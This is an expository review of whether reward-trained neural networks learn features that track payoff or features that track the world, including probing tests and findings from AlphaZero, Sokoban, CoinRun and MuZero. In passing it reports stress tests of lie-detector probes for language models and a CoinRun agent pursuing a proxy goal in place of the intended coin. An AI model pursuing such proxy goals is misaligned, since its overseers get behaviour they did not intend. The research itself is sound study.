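If ten states have different payoffs in random order, the chance that the payoffs steadily rise or steadily fall is 2 in 10!, or about 1 in 1.8 million. A generic payoff function therefore keeps every distinction between states but does not preserve their order. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* is right about generic payoffs if "veridical" means preserving order. But if it means preserving distinctions, the most generic payoffs favour a fully veridical encoding, and a readout could recover the order from it by treating each percept separately.

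This reply works only if the encoding has enough percepts. An agent with three percepts and a thousand states has to merge most of the states, and with one generic payoff function it does best by merging states with similar payoffs, which may have nothing else in common. The argument for interfaces therefore depends on limited capacity as well as a generic payoff function. A chess network has a lot of capacity. Its forecasts of the result are also nearly continuous, so few positions should tie exactly, and merging only those would not simplify its encoding much.

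### Must the same encoding serve every goal?

Both the simulations and the theorem assume that the encoding stays the same across tasks. If an animal could switch to a different encoding for each goal, the results for one payoff would apply to each goal separately.

Berke and colleagues use visual illusions to defend the assumption that perception doesn't change with goals. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. If knowledge doesn't change what we see, goals may not change it either. Psychologists disagree about how far this holds, and the argument explicitly depends on it. Dalla Riva adds that an animal that can partly adjust its perception to its current goal needs a less detailed encoding than one that can't.

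A network can use the same encoding for every goal or, if it receives its goal as part of the input, encode the rest of the input differently for each goal. Language models usually process text from left to right, so their activations at each word depend only on that word and earlier ones. If a question comes after a passage, the activations for the passage are the same whatever the question is, so they have to serve every question that might follow, as the theorem assumes. If the question comes first, the network can encode the passage to suit that question.

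Berke and colleagues mention another exception. An animal that perceives along more dimensions than it has tasks could devote one dimension to each task, and every dimension could then be an interface. A wide network has room for this, and might have one payoff-tracking feature for each task and none that tracks the world independently of payoff. Together, these features would still have to distinguish every pair of states that the tasks distinguish. In the four-state example, one feature might give the payoff for the first task and another the payoff for the second, and the two would identify the state exactly. The theorem applies to the encoding as a whole, and we can infer little from it about what any single feature represents.

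### What if the environment changes?

A changing environment is like a series of tasks. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, give the example of sparrows that eat worms. A mutation that makes the worms smaller spreads because the sparrows prefer large ones. A sparrow whose percepts fit the old payoffs still looks for the same number of worms and goes hungry. A sparrow that can see how big the worms are moves to a place with larger worms or more of them.

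Their earlier paper, *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* (2021), contains two mathematical models. In one, the quantities of two resources rise and fall over time, with x = a cos t and y = b cos εt. The animal's payoff is

U = x + y − xy/I

where the last term represents an interaction between the resources. The interface animal always expects the payoff it had at the start. The other animal, which the paper calls critical realist, perceives x and y but ignores the interaction, so it expects x + y.

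With a = b = 1, I = 4 and ε = 0.9, the payoff at the start is 1.75. The interface animal is exactly right, and the realist is wrong by 0.25. By about t = 0.5 the interface animal has the larger error, and at t = 3.14 it is wrong by more than 3.9, while the realist's error never exceeds 0.25. But the interface animal still has the smaller error for a short time after the start, and it is right again whenever both resources return to their starting levels together, so the paper's claim that the realist does better at every moment after the start cannot be correct.

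The comparison is also unfair to Hoffman. The payoff is always the same function of x and y, and only the quantities change. An interface in Hoffman's sense gives each state a percept according to its payoff, so it would signal the correct U throughout, whereas the animal in the model has only memorised a number. The sparrows are a better example, because the relation between the number of worms and the payoff changes.

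The second model asks how much information an animal should gather. There are N facts about the environment that may become relevant, and the animal knows K of them. In each generation, f harmful changes occur, each doing an average harm of h to an animal that knows nothing about it. Gathering information lowers fitness by Kc/(N − K), where c sets the scale, so complete knowledge would be infinitely expensive. The best amount of knowledge is

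K = N(1 − √(c / (f h)))

If c equals h, the animal should know half the facts when there are four harmful changes per generation and 90% of them when there are 100. The formula depends on the assumption that each extra fact reduces the harm by the same amount. It concerns how much an animal should know, not whether its percepts should follow payoffs or the world. Angelucci and colleagues describe their modelling as only a sketch.

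Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues cite both the 2021 models and Mattes's *The Case Against The Case Against Reality* (2026) for the effect of environmental change. They report that Mattes's paper reuses the code and data that Berke and colleagues published.

A network whose weights are fixed after training is in the same position as the sparrows. Training cannot favour a distinction for its future use, so changes in payoff can prepare the network only if they happen during training.

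### Recovering a world model from behaviour

The results so far show which encodings suit a given set of tasks. Another group of theorems shows what we can infer about an agent's knowledge if it performs well across many situations.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally related variables. The environment can shift, for instance because someone fixes the value of a variable, and the agent knows which shift occurred. They prove that if the agent chooses the best action under a sufficiently large set of shifts, the environment's causal model can be recovered from its choices. If the agent performs only nearly as well as possible, the recovered model is approximate, and it becomes more accurate as the agent improves.

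The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent earns a point for carrying an umbrella when the street is wet or leaving it at home when the street is dry. It rains on 20% of days. In this single environment, a perfect agent always leaves the umbrella at home, which tells us only that it treats rain as less likely than not. Now suppose we tell the agent that a sprinkler will soak the street on a randomly chosen share s of days. The probability of a wet street becomes

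s + (1 − s) × 0.2

which passes one half when s is 0.375. If the agent starts to carry the umbrella at exactly that share, we can work backwards and infer that it puts the chance of rain at 20%. An agent with a different estimate would switch at a different share, and would earn less than it could for some values of s.

The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the environment, since an agent that should always carry an umbrella doesn't need to know anything about the weather. It also requires that the decision not influence the other variables that affect the payoff. The recovered model covers only variables that causally influence the payoff, so it would not include the lamp in the robot's room. In this respect, the theorem supports ecological rather than full veridicality.

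*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the range of shifts with a range of goals. The environment stays the same, but the agent can follow instructions that involve many steps. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light with probability P. We offer the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 presses, that the light comes on at most r times or that it comes on more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A good agent picks the more likely goal. If P is 0.2, its choice should change when r is close to 20, so the value of r at which the choice changes gives an estimate of P.

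If the agent's chance of success on every goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of 11 steps, 0.06 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. Longer goals matter more than near-perfect performance, because even with δ = 0.5 the error is at most 0.08 at 101 steps. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment.

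At n = 1 the formula gives no limit on the error, and Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for agents that optimise only for the next step. Such an agent only has to pick the button that is more likely to turn on the light. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 20% and 10% or 90% and 10%, so its behaviour reveals only their ranking. A language model in pretraining also predicts only one word ahead, but it isn't exempt in the same way, because it outputs probabilities and log loss penalises errors in them.

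The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also requires the agent to perform well on every goal in a very large set, including many that no one would think of giving it. Real agents may do well on common goals and badly on unusual ones, and then the guarantee doesn't cover the parts of the environment that only the unusual goals involve.

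Recovering a model from behaviour is also different from finding one in the activations. We calculate P from the agent's answers to many hypothetical goals. The network that produces those answers might store P in a single readable feature, or it might use thousands of narrow rules that together give the same number. If two networks behave identically, we recover the same model from both, even if they differ internally as much as the two networks that draw the skull.

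Later work extends this approach. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents "selection theorems" for decisions made under uncertainty, which let us infer from an agent's performance what it must have inside it. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of World Models in Optimal Reward Maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) returns to agents that maximise a reward.

The best policy for one reward may carry far less information than a full model of the environment. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, a policy that names one action in each state is one of 4¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so it carries at most 200 bits. A full model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It contains 39,600 independent probabilities, 99 for each of the 400 pairs of state and action, because the 100 probabilities for each pair must add up to 1. Even at one bit per probability,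 we would need the best policies for at least 198 different rewards to recover the model. AlphaZero learns to play for one reward, so its choice of moves alone could never determine a full model of this kind, although its network may encode far more about the board than its moves reveal.

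## How can an experiment tell a payoff-tracking feature from a world-tracking one?

A network trained for one reward needs to make only a few distinctions but may make many others, so theory alone cannot determine what a given feature tracks. Researchers usually use a probe to find out. Suppose a network is trained to steer a robot through a building to a parcel, with a higher reward the sooner the robot arrives. A door on the way is sometimes locked, in which case the robot has to fetch a key. Suppose also that researchers train a probe on the network's activations, and it predicts whether the door is locked with 90% accuracy.

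The network might still have no feature for the lock. Locked doors cause delays, so the probe may have found a signal for low reward. Or the probe may have learned the task itself, computing the answer from details of the scene that the activations preserve. Even if the activations carry the information in a form that is easy to read out, the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers can separate these possibilities with five tests.

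### Test 1: same payoff, different door

Suppose the researchers tried the probe on 1,000 situations, half with a low value under the best play and half with a high one.

| | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 450 | 50 |
| Door unlocked | 50 | 450 |

A signal that recorded only whether the value was low would classify 900 of these correctly, which is the probe's score.

The researchers therefore look for pairs of situations with the same value and the same best move. In one, the door is locked and the robot needs 20 steps, including the trip for the key. In the other, the door is unlocked but the parcel is further away, so the robot also needs 20 steps. In both, the best next move is forward along a corridor. They collect 100 such pairs and use them to test the probe and a second feature that also seems to respond to locked doors.

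| Accuracy on "door is locked" | All situations | Equal value and best move |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90% | 52% |
| Second feature | 88% | 88% |

Guessing would score 50% on the pairs, and with 200 situations a two-point gap is well within chance. The pairing matters because 450 of the 500 low-value situations in the first table have locked doors, so a probe that always answered "locked" would score 90% on those.

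The fall to 52% shows that the probe's direction follows value, or something close to it, but not that the network lacks information about the lock. Value was a good predictor in the probe's training data, so the probe could score well using value alone. The second feature already shows that the network has information about the lock, and the researchers could also test for it by fitting a new probe on matched situations.

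The second feature's 88% means that it separates situations by more than their value and best next move. It may still not represent a locked door, since it might respond to a red light above the door or to later moves in the robot's route, which differ when the robot has to fetch a key. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses a stricter standard for agents that steer small machines with hidden states. Two states count as equivalent only if they have the same optimal value and the same optimal actions for every number of remaining steps.

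For the robot, a standard this strict would mostly leave situations in which the lock makes no difference, such as when the parcel is on the robot's side of the door. A network might register the lock only when the route goes through the door, so failing the stricter test is weaker evidence against a world-tracking feature than failing the ordinary test.

The researchers should also match the network's forecast, which may differ from the true value. If the network wrongly rates locked doors as worse in some of the pairs, a feature that follows the forecast will separate the two members of those pairs. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain activity. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, a 2016 tutorial, warns that a classifier will probably use any difference between the classes. For example, if people always press the left button for animals, the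 classifier may detect the button press.

A similar test has defeated lie detectors for language models, which are probes trained to distinguish a model's true statements from its false ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions both normally and in a role such as that of a flat-earther. They then placed the true and false answers after the same instruction to play a flat-earther. Their score is the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

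One probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when the model was told to answer wrongly. It fell below 0.5 because false answers now suited the instruction, which reversed the usual correlation rather than just removing it. A new probe, trained partly on questions the model was told to answer wrongly, scored 0.98 in both conditions. The activations therefore contained information about truth in both conditions, but the first probe's direction had tracked something else.

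### Test 2: same door, different payoff

Next, the researchers keep the door locked and vary the payoff. The payoff must depend on something unrelated to the door, such as a label that makes the parcel worth 1 or 10 points. The table gives invented average activations for three features. A is the probe's direction, B is the second feature, and C is new.

| | Locked, low value | Unlocked, low value | Locked, high value | Unlocked, high value |
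|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Feature A changes with the payoff, and B does not. C is active only when the door is locked and the value is low, so it depends on both. Researchers who had compared only low-value situations would have mistaken C for B.

This test is informative only about features that respond to the door, because a feature whose activation never changes would also be unaffected by payoff. Small changes in B would not mean that a feature tracks payoff, because a network can encode the lock and the value in overlapping sets of neurons.

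### Test 3: random labels and untrained networks

A probe's score depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random label, so "dog" might always have label 17. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's score on the part-of-speech task minus its score on the control task.

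| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher on the real task, but its score is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe can also learn nearly all of the random labels.

For the robot, the researchers could give each floor plan a random label and test how well a probe learns these labels. They could also shuffle the real labels among situations of equal value. The share of locked doors at each value would stay the same, so a probe that beats the same probe with shuffled labels must use something besides value. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to position in a chain of thought, which affects the outcome its probes predict. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat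 controls whose labels were shuffled only within each position.

However, a probe's accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on this control task drops substantially when the activations come from a network with random weights.

A separate test, comparing the trained network with an untrained one, shows whether training had anything to do with the result. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that builds molecules and was rewarded for a measure of their drug-likeness. Probes with shuffled labels performed at chance, so the real scores did not come from memorisation. But probes of an untrained copy did almost as well on all eleven properties. A probe for drug-likeness explained 58.6% of the variation in that property using the trained network and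 58.1% using the untrained one.

The reward, drug-likeness, was about as easy to read from the network before training as after. Software can calculate drug-likeness from a molecule's structure, which the network receives as input. A successful probe for payoff is therefore not evidence that reward training built a payoff-tracking feature.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the trained network with many random ones. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so with 100 random networks it cannot be lower than about 0.01. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They beat guessing at every layer, but were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. *Automated Interpretability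 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which got similar interpretability scores on trained and random networks.

If an untrained network passes test 1 for the lock as well as the trained one does, the trained network may still have a world-tracking feature, but reward training did not create it. This could happen often, since gradient descent may not change the distinctions a random layer already makes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler baseline, a probe on the input, for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

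### Test 4: change the feature and watch the robot

None of these comparisons shows whether the network uses the feature. For that, the researchers have to change it. They can take the activations h from one situation and h′ from another, and copy across only the part that lies along the feature's direction d (a vector of length 1):

h_new = h + (d · h′ − d · h) d

Suppose the robot is at a junction with the unlocked door ahead, the key to the left, and a desk to the right where it can give up in exchange for a small fixed reward. The researchers replace the feature's current value with its value from a situation where the door is locked. If the network uses the feature as information about the lock, the robot should turn left to get the key. If the feature only signals poor prospects, the robot should turn right and give up.

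Experimenters should repeat the test with the key in other places, because a feature that means "turn left" would pass the first trial. They should also make changes of the same size in random directions, as Allchin does, since any large change can disturb behaviour.

If the robot carries on as before, the network may not use the feature, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how the second can happen. For a set of uncorrelated directions, a linear probe gives each one the weight

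w = c / (s + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the property, s is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1, and ignores another with variance 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the unused direction dominates the probe. If λ/n is 1, they are 0.2 and 0.001.

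Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, by copying one person's birth year into the activations for another. The unpenalised probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but edits along its direction did not bring the model's answers any closer to the copied year. Edits along a penalised probe's direction roughly halved the squared error. Checking a probe on new data does not always expose the problem. In a smaller model, the unpenalised probe was also more accurate on new examples, but edits along its direction still had almost no effect.

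Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that ranked highly both in the probe and in estimated influence on the output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked highly only in the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in a network that counts objects in images, where some activations affected the count even though probes could barely read the count from them.

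A feature that has no effect on behaviour may still track payoffs, because networks can leave payoff information unused. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of language models acting as agents often ranked the better move first while the agent chose a worse one. Edits along the probe's direction had limited effects. The agents were influenced more consistently by edits based on how the activations naturally change when, for example, a square on a grid is blocked instead of free. The robot's researchers could likewise base edits on pairs of scenes that differ only in the lock.

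A successful edit can also be misleading, because it may create activations that never occur naturally. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Replacing the first point's second coordinate with the second point's gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that in a setting like this, enough copying must produce such points.

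The network may then behave as expected for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then searched automatically for a direction that would switch the model between "he" and "she". With the more easily detectable types of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the planted one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of this problem, though the check can miss subtler cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task when they barred the search from the directions most likely to be genuine.

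An edit may also change more than the researchers intended. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores edits for completeness (how fully they change the chosen property) and selectivity (here, how little they change others). For the robot, the value signal is the property most likely to change by accident. The researchers can therefore make a separate edit along the value direction that lowers the network's forecast by the same amount as the first edit. If the separate edit also makes the robot fetch the key, the first edit's result is not evidence that the network uses the lock feature as information about the lock.

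### Test 5: same building, different reward

The last test changes the reward but keeps the environment the same. An encoding that suits one reward can fail under another, as it would for Hoffman's water-seeking robot. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) gives a similar example, based on work by Lehnert and colleagues. An agent on a grid of three rows and three columns earns a point for reaching the right-hand column, so it can encode all nine squares identically and always move right. If the goal moves to the middle column, the agent needs an encoding that distinguishes the columns.

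Researchers can run this test by freezing the robot's encoding and training only a new readout, which shows whether the old features are enough for the new reward. They can also train a new network from scratch and look for the same features. The most informative new reward is one that the lock doesn't affect, such as a point for reaching a window on the robot's side of the door.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran a similar experiment on networks trained with labels to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and another on the same amount of ordinary data. In one type of network, probes for tense scored 82.8% after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training.

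Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network on the ordinary task with random word representations instead, the probe scored about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. A feature that remains when the reward changes may therefore have nothing to do with either reward, and researchers need the untrained network from test 3 to find out.

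Researchers also need several networks trained with the old reward, because features can differ between training runs for reasons unrelated to payoff. Even when A S and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same activations, most features matched no better across runs than random directions. Researchers should therefore identify a lock feature in each network by how it responds to locked doors, rather than by its position in a list or its direction.

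If the lock feature disappears when the new reward makes the lock irrelevant, this would suggest that the original network learned the feature because locks affected its reward. The feature would still not be payoff-tracking in that network, because Feature B distinguished locked from unlocked doors even when their values were equal.

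## What has been found inside networks trained by reward alone?

Most researchers who looked inside reward-trained networks wanted to know whether the networks had learned chess concepts, plans or a usable model of a game. They rarely compared different situations with the same value and best move, so many of their results fit payoff-tracking and world-tracking features equally well. An experiment on memory comes closest to distinguishing the two kinds of feature.

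### Agents that have to remember

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) used a genetic algorithm to breed controllers for a simulated agent. The agent has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones as they fall diagonally towards it. Its four upward-facing sensors have a gap in the middle, so a small block and a large one can produce the same reading. The agent has to combine readings from different moments to tell them apart.

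The experiment measured how much the controller's internal states M reveal about the world E beyond what the current sensor readings S reveal:

R = I(E; M | S)

Suppose a reading fits a small block and a large block equally well. The internal states add one bit of information if they identify which block it is, and none if they only reflect the reading.

Marstaller and colleagues ran evolution 200 times each for neural networks and for "Markov brains", in which logic gates connect nodes that are either on or off. Over 10,000 generations, average fitness and average R rose for both. Among the final Markov brains, those with higher R also tended to be fitter (rank correlation 0.55), but the final neural networks showed no such tendency (−0.10). In an earlier experiment with neural networks whose wiring could not evolve, R had stayed roughly constant while fitness rose. The link between fitness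 and representation was therefore weakest in the controllers most like today's networks, whose wiring is usually fixed.

The experiment did not vary the world while holding value constant. It described the world by four facts, including the block's size and direction of movement, and the agent needs those facts to decide where to go. M also included the nodes that move the agent, so R partly measured its choice of action. A better test would have included a fact with no effect on the score, such as colour.

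Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) added variables of that kind in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They used Q-learning to train recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. In one task, the agent starts in a corridor beside a sign that shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. It has to remember the sign while it walks 50 steps. The treasure is worth 4 points, and later rewards count for slightly less.

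The 51 positions and two signs make 102 states, so knowing the state fully takes log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. In the best agents, the hidden state carried up to about 6.5 of these bits. The position accounts for at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.67 of them, so at least 0.8 bits must be about the treasure's location.

Until the agent reaches the crossroads, however, its best move is to keep walking and its position has the same value wherever the treasure is. A feature that tracked only value and the next move would be the same in both versions of the corridor, but these networks represented the two versions differently. This counts as world-tracking on the ordinary matched-pair test, but not on Allchin's stricter standard, which also considers the best actions at later steps, because the agent will need the treasure's location when it reaches the crossroads.

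Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or more variables that drift at random, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. These variables never affect the reward or the best action, so situations that differ only in them have equal value by any standard. During training, the hidden states came to carry less information about these variables and more about the maze. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. The same happened when the agent had to climb a mountain using noisy altitude readings.

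This is evidence that reward training suppresses distinctions that do not affect payoff, but the training did not remove them all. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the maze itself, because there was much more to know about them.

The result may also depend on the kind of network. In a recurrent network, information that isn't copied forward at each step tends to fade as new inputs arrive. In a network that processes each input separately, a useless distinction can survive because nothing overwrites it.

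### Networks that lose dimensions

Some researchers have found a more general simplification, in which a layer's activations come to vary mainly along a few directions. Each direction has a singular value, which gives the strength of the activations along it. The researchers measure the simplification by the effective rank, commonly defined as the number of singular values, counting from the largest, needed to reach 99% of their total. If the values are 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.01, the two largest make up 99.3% of the total, so the effective rank is 2.

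*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that the effective rank of a network's learned features can collapse in Q-learning. On Atari games, a dataset four times as large did not prevent the collapse.

A payoff-tracking encoding would also make fewer distinctions, and a later finding fits this explanation well. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a consistent decline only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that has never found a reward has no evidence that any state is worth more than another, so an encoding that tracked only payoff would not distinguish between states.

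But agents usually play poorly when their representations collapse, whereas merging states of equal payoff should do no harm. In a version of Pong with sparse rewards, one agent learned the game only after its rank had recovered. Its collapsed encoding may have suited the payoffs it had already encountered but lacked the distinctions it needed to learn about new ones.

*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found similar collapses with PPO, another common training algorithm, even though PPO discourages large changes to the agent's behaviour in a single update.

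As with the count of dimensions in Shai and colleagues' experiment, a fall in effective rank does not necessarily mean that information has disappeared. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the largest singular values tend to outgrow the smaller ones. The activations may still vary as much as before along the weaker directions.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) examined 234 training runs, mostly of simulated walking and running robots. In 204 of them, the effective rank was highest before training, when the weights were still random. Part of the later decline in rank may therefore be the loss of random distinctions rather than learned ones. None of this work held value equal. The effective rank also counts directions without identifying what they represent.

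### Concepts and plans in game-playing networks

The AlphaZero probes are among the best-known evidence that self-play produces human-like concepts. McGrath and colleagues measured each probe's success by r², the share of a score's variation that the probe predicts. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. But that evaluation is Stockfish's estimate of who is winning, so a network that tracks payoff would give the same result.

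The probes also found more specific concepts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. Probes trained on the input board and probes trained to predict random numbers served as controls.

These comparisons did not hold value equal either. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of the result from human concepts. Material (the strength of each side's pieces) became useful after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000. Since these concepts help predict the forecast, a probe for king safety could get some of its accuracy from a signal that the position is bad for AlphaZero.

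In well-trained networks, the probes for threats and material did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. This is harder to explain if the probes relied on a general signal for value, because they should then have done better near the output, where the network has almost finished its forecast. The early layers therefore probably contained something more specific, which later layers used and then discarded or encoded in a form that a simple probe cannot read. This is indirect evidence for features that track the world. Comparing positions that have the same value and the same best move would give stronger evidence.

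*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* later extracted concepts from AlphaZero without human labels or a list chosen in advance, and four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated them. We cannot tell which of these concepts the network would still distinguish among positions with the same value and best move. The same is true of the components that Lin and colleagues found in Leela Chess Zero.

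The strongest causal evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al.) studies an agent with no built-in model of the game. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicts whether the agent will later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe's only input is the 32 activations at that square in one layer.

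Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long one. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

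| Layer | Agent's route, probe edits | Agent's route, random edits | Box's route, probe edits | Box's route, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore uses these features, and they cannot signal only how good or bad its prospects are, because that would not specify a route. But they represent the agent's own future moves, not facts about the puzzle that hold whatever the agent does. Two puzzles can have the same value and the same best next move but need different pushes later. A plan feature would differ between them, just as the memory of the sign differs between the two versions of the corridor. It would therefore pass the ordinary matched-pair test even if it tracked only the best actions over the whole puzzle. Bush and colleagues did not hold value equal, since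 the long route was worse than the short one.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) changes details of a game state and records how a reward-trained agent's forecast of future reward responds. It found that an agent without an explicit world model had learned which conditions it must meet for particular achievements, and what raises or lowers its health. The method can only reveal distinctions that affect the forecast, so it would miss a feature that separated two situations of equal value.

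*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two systems that were not trained by reward alone. IRIS and DIAMOND learn to predict what a game will show next, and the paper studied them on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes read the state of the game from the systems' activations almost as well as more flexible probes did, and editing the activations confirmed that the systems used this information. Their training penalises a wrong prediction about the screen even when the mistake has no effect on the score, so finding the game state in them is not evidence that reward alone would have produced it.

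*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem that capable agents contain world models. The theorem now also covers agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

### Unfamiliar levels and unfamiliar moves

In other experiments, researchers change the situation after training and observe what the agent does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline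 agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain this small difference.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that forecasts reward. They compared its forecasts for 950 images, with and without a coin, from different stages of a level. The forecast was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

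In the altered levels, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, so it was tracking a place rather than reward, even though it looks as though it tracked reward without understanding its source. The end of a level is as much a fact about the world as a coin is. In training, the coin and the end wall always appeared together, so the agent could treat them as one thing without losing any reward.

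The experiment doesn't show whether the network had a coin feature that it didn't use. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's forecast and which parts of the image influenced it most, but did not probe the hidden layers for the coin. The forecast was about the same for images with and without a coin, so these images would suit a matched-pair test, at least for the critic.

Other results show that the payoff alone does not determine which features an agent relies on. In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the payoff cannot explain why the agent preferred colour.

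The two parts of the CoinRun agent also learned different cues from the same reward. The critic's forecast of reward peaked just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor, which chooses actions, kept going through it in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it.

In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The surplus keys earned no points, so the agent was again following objects in the world that had predicted payoff during training.

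MuZero is a more direct test of training on payoffs, because the model it learns of its environment only has to predict rewards, values and the moves that its search prefers, not what the environment looks like. This objective is close to the value equivalence described earlier. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout.

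The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over short horizons, but their errors grew with the number of steps, even for moves the agents would make. Errors were larger for sequences of moves the agents were unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models' evaluations of the better policies the same agents developed later in training were also very inaccurate.

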